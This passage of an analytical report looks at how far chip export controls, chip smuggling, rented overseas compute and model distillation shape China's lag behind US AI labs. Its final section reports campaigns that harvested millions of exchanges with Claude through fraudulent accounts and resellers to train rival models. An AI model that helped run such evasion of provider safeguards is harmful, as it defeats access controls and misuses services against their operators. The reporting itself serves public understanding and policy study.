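In the larger case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged several people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that these servers have the computing power of about 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other case rests on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went.

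Smaller cases are better established. A plea deal with the company Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025).

Customs records offer a rough check on estimates of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100 chips. Since Malaysia is only one route, this supports a smuggling total in the hundreds of thousands, but it is too rough to show whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million.

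Prices suggest that smugglers have not met demand. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier.

### Rented chips

Remote access is the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the least certain. For the newsletter The Substrate, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits on it. Her upper limit starts with the 20 million H100e that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold between 2022 and the end of 2025:

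1. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves about 16 million.
2. Removing the capacity that the leading American AI laboratories use leaves about 11 million.
3. Removing other buyers that do not offer compute for rent leaves about 9 million.

Chinese companies could not have rented more than that, and King thinks they rented far less. Her lower figure of about 670,000 H100e is the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and she considers it more likely. ChinaTalk's 1.03 million is higher partly because it allows for unreported deals.

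A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies suggests that the renting was growing quickly. The bank expected the November rule on remote access to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 for each of Nvidia's current chips, that would be more than a million chips. This count overstates how many chips Chinese customers rent, because the revenue includes other equipment and the data centres also serve other customers. Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue, since buyers elsewhere are waiting for the same chips.

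The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. This is some evidence for the smuggling and renting estimates taken together, but the patterns cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

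### How much the ratio moves

IFP estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, or about 15 million of the 20 million H100e in King's count. ChinaTalk's central estimate for China is 2.8 million, which makes the American advantage 5.3 to one, close to the five to one that the AI Futures Project assumed for 2024. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

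| Input | Ratio at the low estimate | Ratio at the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips (290,000 or 1.6 million) | 5.6 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Rented chips (600,000 or 1.8 million) | 6.2 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Chips from Chinese designers (560,000 or 1.1 million) | 6.0 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |

The estimate depends more on whether analysts count a source of chips at all than on the source's exact size. The American advantage is 8.3 to one without rented chips, and 11 to one without smuggled chips as well. On these figures, the 11-fold advantage that supporters of tighter rules sometimes cite leaves out smuggled chips that are already in China and that better enforcement cannot now remove.

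Counting only the compute each country added in 2026 gives the same ratio, about 11 to one. Huawei adds 880,000 H100e, and the other Chinese designers bring that to about 1.1 million if they keep their share of ChinaTalk's estimate. Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn quarter add at most 90,000. Smuggling would add 312,000 if it matched ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025. The Chinese total is about 1.5 million, compared with 17 million for the American share, three-quarters, of Nvidia's production. If Beijing had let in a million H200s, the ratio would have been about seven to one. Including chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would raise the American figure, and including rented chips would raise the Chinese one.

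The new rule on remote access could therefore change the balance more than any plausible error in the estimates of Chinese production. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, they would lose more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of their total. The ratio would hardly change if they kept that compute through smaller data centres or licences.

### What one laboratory can use

Harithas argues that national totals matter less than the compute one laboratory can gather for a single training run. The chips for one run have to work together through very fast connections, usually at one site, but China's compute is spread over many companies, several kinds of chip and data centres in different countries. Most of it is also used to answer users' questions. In ChinaTalk's analysis of demand, a year of training and research on Chinese models needs a cluster of about 128,000 H100e, out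 of a minimum total demand of 558,000.

McGuire's warning about the H200 was mainly about Chinese companies concentrating chips in one place. He imagined Nvidia selling three million to China in 2026, split equally among four companies. Each company could then have put 750,000 in a single data centre, making it about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation when he wrote. The roughly 10,000 chips that several Chinese companies have received are about one seventy-fifth of that 750,000.

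Smuggled chips are hard to concentrate in one place because they often arrive in small lots. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, although Epoch AI lists far larger deals. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips when they fail. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the smuggled compute in China is 660,000 H100e, about as much as the American company xAI had at the end of 2025.

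Rented chips are easier to use together, because a cloud company can build a large cluster and rent it to one customer. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models this way because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this delay should not prevent training, which is correct because the chips that must exchange data constantly are in the same building. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The November rule also covers large rented clusters, so a company could lose its best training site while China's total computing power fell much less.

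Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system is designed to link 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together provide about 4,100 H100e, and the largest training runs would need many such systems. Connections between distant chips are slower than those between neighbours, so engineers must arrange the work carefully to keep the chips busy. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

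## How does a shortage of computing power become a delay?

American companies have roughly five to eleven times as much compute as Chinese ones, depending on which chips analysts count. To forecast the effect of chip controls, analysts have to convert a ratio like that into months of delay. They base the conversion on two regularities in how AI models have improved.

### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

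A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the compute used to train it. On an index such as Epoch AI's, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 3,000 times as much compute as those of early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

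Developers also get more out of the same compute by improving their algorithms and training data. Researchers call this algorithmic or software progress, and they measure it by how much less compute it takes to reach the same level of ability. If training a model takes a million chip-hours one year and training an equally good one takes 100,000 the next, software progress has been tenfold. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain. If a company gets five times as many chip-hours and makes its software three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 15-fold.

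The rate of software progress is poorly known. Analysts usually estimate it by picking a level of ability and fitting a trend to the models that reached it with less and less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. An influential estimate from 2024 was threefold for pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated sixfold with its main method and tenfold when the team searched directly for models that matched earlier ones on less compute. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

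The estimates differ so much partly because developers seldom disclose their training compute. Analysts also underestimate the compute behind models trained on a stronger model's answers, because they leave out the compute used to produce the stronger model.

### From a ratio to a number of months

A simple model connects the two regularities to the lag. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, and the follower has equally good software but always 1/R as much compute.

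1. The follower's effective compute today is the frontier's divided by R.
2. The frontier's own effective compute L years ago was today's level divided by G^L.
3. The follower is therefore L years behind when G^L = R.
4. Taking logarithms gives L = ln R / ln G.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). With threefold software progress, G is 12. A follower with one-fifth of the leader's compute is then about 8 months behind, and one with one-tenth is about 11 months behind. Doubling the shortage adds only about three months because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's.

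The table repeats the calculation for other published growth rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly software progress | G | Lag with 5 times less compute | Lag with 10 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025) | 3× | 12 | 7.8 months | 11.1 months |
| 5× (frontier training runs since 2020) | 3× | 15 | 7.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
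| 2.5× (all AI chips sold) | 3× | 7.5 | 9.6 months | 13.7 months |
| 2.5× | 10× | 25 | 6.0 months | 8.6 months |

The last two rows may describe the late 2020s better than the present. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a growing share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once the top companies use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on total production. The frontier would then advance more slowly, so the same ratio of compute would mean a longer delay.

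If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, the national ratio would rise from 5.3 to 8.3 on ChinaTalk's estimates. By the formula, that would lengthen the lag by only about two months if G is 12, and by about six weeks if G is 50. A lag of 12 months requires R to equal G, and a lag of 24 months requires R to equal G squared. With G at 12, the upper end of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month scenario would require a 144-fold advantage in compute. That is far more than any analyst estimates, so a forecaster who expects a 24-month lead has to rely on something besides the size of training runs.

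The two kinds of lag differ when the frontier and the follower grow at different rates. The forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier, depends on the follower's own growth rate, g, and equals ln R / ln g. If the frontier grows 12-fold a year and the follower eightfold, a fivefold shortage means a backward-looking lag of about 8 months and a forward-looking lag of about 9. In this case the shortage also widens each year, so both lags lengthen.

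### What the formula leaves out

The model is only illustrative. Its main omissions are these:

- Differences between companies. A national ratio hides how unequal individual developers are. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).
- Differences in software. Some developers have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that the same simplification may distort estimates of software progress severely.
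- What the compute is for. Serving users, running experiments and training the final model all draw on the same chips.
- Feedback from AI to AI research, which could raise G for the leader alone.

The assumption of equal software is also doubtful because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments 30 times larger. A developer with few chips therefore gains less from such a method, even if it knows every detail.

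If all software progress depended on scale in this way, the follower would be as capable as the leader was when the leader had the same amount of compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be 12 months behind. The measured lag is about half that, so some software progress probably reaches developers with few chips. Epoch AI also notes that the study extrapolates its results to training runs 100,000 times larger than its biggest experiments, and that better data, which may not depend on scale, explains much of the recent progress.

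Under the formula, a six-month lag corresponds to a shortage R equal to the square root of G, which is 3.5 when G is 12 and about 7 when G is 50. Zhipu and MiniMax have shortages well above both figures, so Chinese developers seem to make up for part of the shortage in other ways.

### Copying what already works

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer with little compute might catch up with the leaders: inventing better methods than theirs, copying their methods, or training on the output of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than it helps the others. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in effective compute unchanged.

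Inventing better methods probably favours the leaders. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so testing them takes compute. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Those early in their careers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Scarcity pushes Chinese developers towards riskier ideas that save compute. In his testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) cites a DeepSeek technique, since adopted by Zhipu, that reduces the computation needed to process long texts, and a Moonshot model that runs on 4-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation. But the Transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

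Copying a method takes less compute than inventing it because the follower knows that it works and can skip many failed attempts. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, using perhaps half the compute. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

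Methods also spread without espionage. The AI Futures Project points out that a competitor can learn a lot by talking to a developer's model, reading its papers and hiring its staff. It expects secrecy to slow this only partly, since strict security would drive researchers away.

Copying has limits, however. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so learning from others does not replace their own research. American companies also read Chinese papers, and the movement of researchers mostly favours them. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025.

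Of the three routes, only training on a stronger model's output clearly helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a developer several times more efficient, but less than ten times. If the gain were threefold, a tenfold compute shortage would act like a 3.3-fold one, and the lag at G = 12 would fall from 11 months to 6. Six months is close to the measured lag, but many other combinations of numbers would also fit. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, and that the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029.

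### Experiments and users also take compute

DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, became famous for costing less than $6 million. Gregory Allen, who testified to the House science committee in 2025, traced the figure to DeepSeek's own paper, which multiplied 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by $2 an hour. The figure covered only the final pretraining run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) compares those experiments to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on a formula.

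Clever researchers might partly make up for experiments that a lab lacks the compute to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their two models, researchers could readily substitute for compute, but in the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments have become, they could not.

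The final pretraining run also uses a shrinking share of compute. Qian reports SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share at OpenAI and Anthropic will fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training's share will rise from 5 to 55 percent. Most estimates of software progress mainly reflect pretraining, so they may be a poor guide to progress in the areas where the leading labs now use their chips.

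Serving users also takes compute away from research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands took most of his team's resources, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. Suppose an American company has five times the compute of a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company uses a quarter. The American advantage in research compute is then tenfold, and the lag at G = 12 rises from 8 months to 11.

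A company short of computing power can avoid research delays by giving its researchers priority over its customers. Customers then get slow service and usage limits, but benchmark scores hardly change because running a benchmark takes few chips. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, Moonshot acknowledged that its service was very slow after it released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble.

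Publishing the weights also helps, Chan says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, because American companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips can then host the model. The developer can win users around the world even if it lacks the hardware to serve them, but the hosts collect some of the revenue it might have spent on its next model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

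The formula gives a constant lag as long as both sides grow at the same rate, but that changes if the leader's models help to build their successors. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

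If a follower starts six months behind and keeps improving at the old pace while the leader improves 1.9 times as fast, then after a year the follower would be where the leader was about 9 months earlier. At its own pace, it would need another 17 months to reach the leader's current level. A speed advantage like this could produce the lead in Anthropic's first scenario without a 144-fold advantage in compute.

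Chinese researchers also use AI assistants, so their pace would rise too. But they lack the newest models, some of which Anthropic uses only internally, and the chips to run many copies at once. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had less than doubled. Staff may overestimate their own gains, and faster staff cannot shorten every step of research.

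METR (2026) had earlier listed factors that could end such an acceleration early, including shortages of data and of compute for training or experiments. Its researchers did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

A compute shortage could also widen the gap by slowing software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the growth of OpenAI's research compute with growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the tasks take people. The two grew at nearly the same exponential rate, and in the paper's model, slower growth in compute slows growth in task length proportionally. Under that model, a Chinese developer whose compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's would fall further behind each year.

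### How long a rule takes to act

A ban on chip sales leaves buyers with the chips they already have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which BIS barred in October 2023, 14 months before the model came out. According to RAND, DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the first controls. Similarly, when the United States limited exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Huawei had a stockpile that was expected to last into 2026.

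Building new capacity also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company buying tens of thousands of chips usually waits about half a year for them. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, and training and refining the model adds months. A rule on chips therefore takes one to two years to affect Chinese models, and longer where stockpiles are large.

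Limits on chipmaking equipment take even longer to affect AI because they first have to reduce factory output. Seven years after SMIC failed to get its first EUV machine, Chinese factories still print their best chips with older machines that need several passes for each fine pattern, which raises costs and yields fewer working chips. New equipment limits would probably affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models a year or two after that. The AI Futures Project thinks strict limits on equipment and components could delay China's independence in AI chips from the early 2030s to the late 2030s.

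Companies that rent compute, unlike those that own chips, have no hardware to keep using if they lose access, and the November rule takes full effect in February 2027. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The effect will be uneven because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best Chinese ones, while Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Zhipu lack both profits and such reserves (Hindustan Times, *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*).

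These intervals make it easy to credit or blame the wrong policy. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reflects the chips Moonshot could rent in 2025 and early 2026. Any H200s that reached Chinese companies in August 2026 would hardly affect their models before 2027. Washington has changed its rules several times within a single interval, so the effects of different rules overlap.

The delays also give China time to replace foreign chips. The bank UBS expects domestic producers to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That share could rise even if the total supply stays small. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says he expects it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western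 performance.

### Did DeepSeek and Kimi K3 refute the compute view?

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. Days later Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the export controls and the American companies' enormous spending both rest on the assumption that compute determines capability. She thinks a small laboratory with good judgement can train a frontier model with much less compute, even if it cannot afford to serve it. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to question their advantage* reports both views.

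The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, used the release to argue for export-friendly policy and against domestic regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

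*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) made this argument before K3, about Chinese models trained on Nvidia's H20 and other weakened chips, and concluded that better software can overcome limits on hardware. Triolo cites a newer example in Fortune (2026). Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, which he says would have been inconceivable in October 2022. The model's size shows that Chinese chips can sustain a long training run, but not how far the model is behind the frontier.

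K3 is only weak evidence that compute matters little, because Moonshot may have used a great deal of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that the company had gained access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilled Anthropic's Fable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Moonshot denies that its gains came from distillation. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credits Moonshot's talented team with making up for much of the shortage, but adds that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented Nvidia chips, the controls had a gap, which BIS has since tried to close.

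We cannot tell from an efficient model what its developer would have built with as much compute as the leader. Suppose a Chinese company has ten times less compute than the leader and software five times as efficient. With G at 12, it is about three months behind. With equal compute, it would be about eight months ahead, so the shortage delays it by 11 months, as much as it would delay a developer with ordinary software. Observers who see only the three-month gap may wrongly conclude that compute hardly matters. Export controls account for only part of the shortage, since Chinese companies also have less money. UBS analysts put the 2025 capital spending of China's internet leaders at about a tenth of their American peers'.

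Chinese developers complain of the shortage. Lin put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said at the same conference that the gap might be widening. By June Tang was more confident. In response to a forecast that China would match Fable in early 2027, he said it would not take that long.

The counterfactual reply is hard to disprove, because a defender of the compute view can attribute any small lag to skilled engineers. But the view also implies something testable, that the lag should grow when the ratio of compute grows. Epoch AI's explanation, which it calls a weak guess, is that the capability gap has not changed much because the compute gap has not. The loss of rented chips offers a better test, but for China as a whole the formula predicts only one or two extra months of lag. That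 is less than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's lag, which is measured at three to seven months. The effect should be easier to see at Moonshot, which depends on rented chips far more than the average Chinese developer.

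## How much would stopping model theft slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers can offset part of their chip shortage by training on the answers of American models, so a crackdown on this practice could lengthen their lag even if they kept every chip they have. The size of the effect depends on how much they gain from American answers and how much of their access the United States can cut off, and analysts disagree about both.

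### The scale of unauthorised distillation

Most published figures on model theft come from Anthropic, because only the companies that run a model can see who uses it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

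Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. Anthropic attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five, totaling about 190 million exchanges. The last column of the table shows each count divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
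| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's but covers only two weeks, so its daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic gave no counts for the other two companies, MiniMax and SenseTime. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

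Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Better detection may also explain part of the twelvefold rise between February and September.

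OpenAI has made similar accusations without publishing a count. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models but did not name a company.

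American security agencies made the strongest claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. They did not estimate how much it had improved any model. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek published R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its models, but not for the original R1.

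Chinese publications provide evidence that does not depend on American companies. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University translated about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and produced 10,750 examples for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects show that training on American models' output is common and openly discussed. They are thousands of times smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, so they are weak evidence of how developers train flagship models.

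Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers, some by military authors, for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. One team, possibly from the army's rocket force, used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 does. Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so the papers cover American models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung treats them as showing the minimum extent of distillation. He calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models in his summary, but calls its role "not decisive" in his conclusion. Several footnotes seem to cite different papers from the ones he describes, so individual examples need checking.

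Cheung also cites a test in which Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its developer. Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude too. This is weak evidence of model theft, because ordinary web pages contain a lot of text written by American chatbots, and a model can pick up their names from those pages.

### Denials and Beijing's position

China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Chinese officials were softer in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, The Straits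 Times reports. China's industrial policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, though the policy documents do not tell companies to use American models.

Moonshot had credited K3's improvements to the model's architecture. Moonshot made no statement in the first days after the White House accused it in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Anthropic's September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

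*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the White House's claim. The agencies repeated the claim in September, but the timing limits how much Fable can have contributed to K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and US export controls blocked access to it for part of that time. Fable's answers could have influenced the last weeks of K3's post-training, but hardly the long pretraining run before it. Anthropic's account of the Moonshot campaign names only its Opus models. Older American models may have mattered more to K3 than Fable did.

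### What American answers contribute to training

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses of a stronger model's output:

- Synthetic data: the stronger model writes new examples and tasks.
- Reasoning: the developer collects the stronger model's step-by-step working, and its own model learns to imitate it.
- Cleaning: the stronger model removes errors and duplicates from existing data.
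- Grading: the stronger model judges whether the weaker model's answers are good, which tells the weaker model what to repeat.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds open models, estimated how much data the February campaigns collected. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, he put the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly collected by MiniMax. His own institute had used 20 billion tokens for one stage of post-training its Olmo 3 model, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. Lambert concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the post-training abilities of Chinese laboratories.

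He made that judgement before Anthropic published its larger counts. At his rate of tokens per exchange, 190 million exchanges would come to about 2 to 5 trillion tokens. But he also gave reasons that do not depend on volume. Researchers often find that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse, so using them well takes research. Reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the progress in reasoning, also depends on the student's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. The developer has the model try each problem many times and strengthens whatever led to success. Producing these attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's attempts cannot replace them.

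On this view, answers from American models are mainly useful as starting data. A model that almost never solves a problem has almost no successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and tries each problem 64 times, it has a 0.6 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once. If a few thousand good examples raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 96 percent. After that, the model improves through its own practice, and more American answers add little.

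Developers can also get started without a teacher model by beginning with easier problems or by using more compute to make more attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, with reinforcement learning alone. It reasoned well, but its written reasoning was messy and switched between languages. Its base model had learned from web text that may have contained answers from American chatbots, so the experiment was not a perfect test of independence from American models.

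The starting-data argument leaves out grading, which happens during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to score answers. CNAS says the training stages also reinforce one another, because a model with a better start solves more problems during reinforcement learning, and its improved answers can be used in the next pretraining run.

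CNAS also argues that Chinese companies, which face fierce competition at home, would be making a remarkable strategic mistake if distillation were not worthwhile. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because even a small gain would be worth having at the prices available in China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren 2026) reports that Chinese users can buy access to Claude on the grey market at 70 to 90 percent below the official price.

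### Which companies depend on it

Kevin Xu, a technology investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks independent start-ups depend on distillation far more than large companies do. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu lack the data that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw from their own shops, videos and devices. China also has no equivalent of Scale AI or Mercor, American companies that pay engineers, doctors and other experts to write and grade training material. Researchers told a group Xu travelled with that they had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor.

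Xu expects the end of distillation to be "a temporary setback" for the start-ups. A data industry needs customers more than advanced technology and is much easier to build than an EUV machine. If he is right, ending distillation would add to the lag at first and matter less each year as data from Chinese suppliers replaced answers from American models.

Xu took the absence of large companies from the February disclosure as support for his view. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign of all. A large company may still need the answers less than a start-up does, but the size of its campaign doesn't show how much it needs them.

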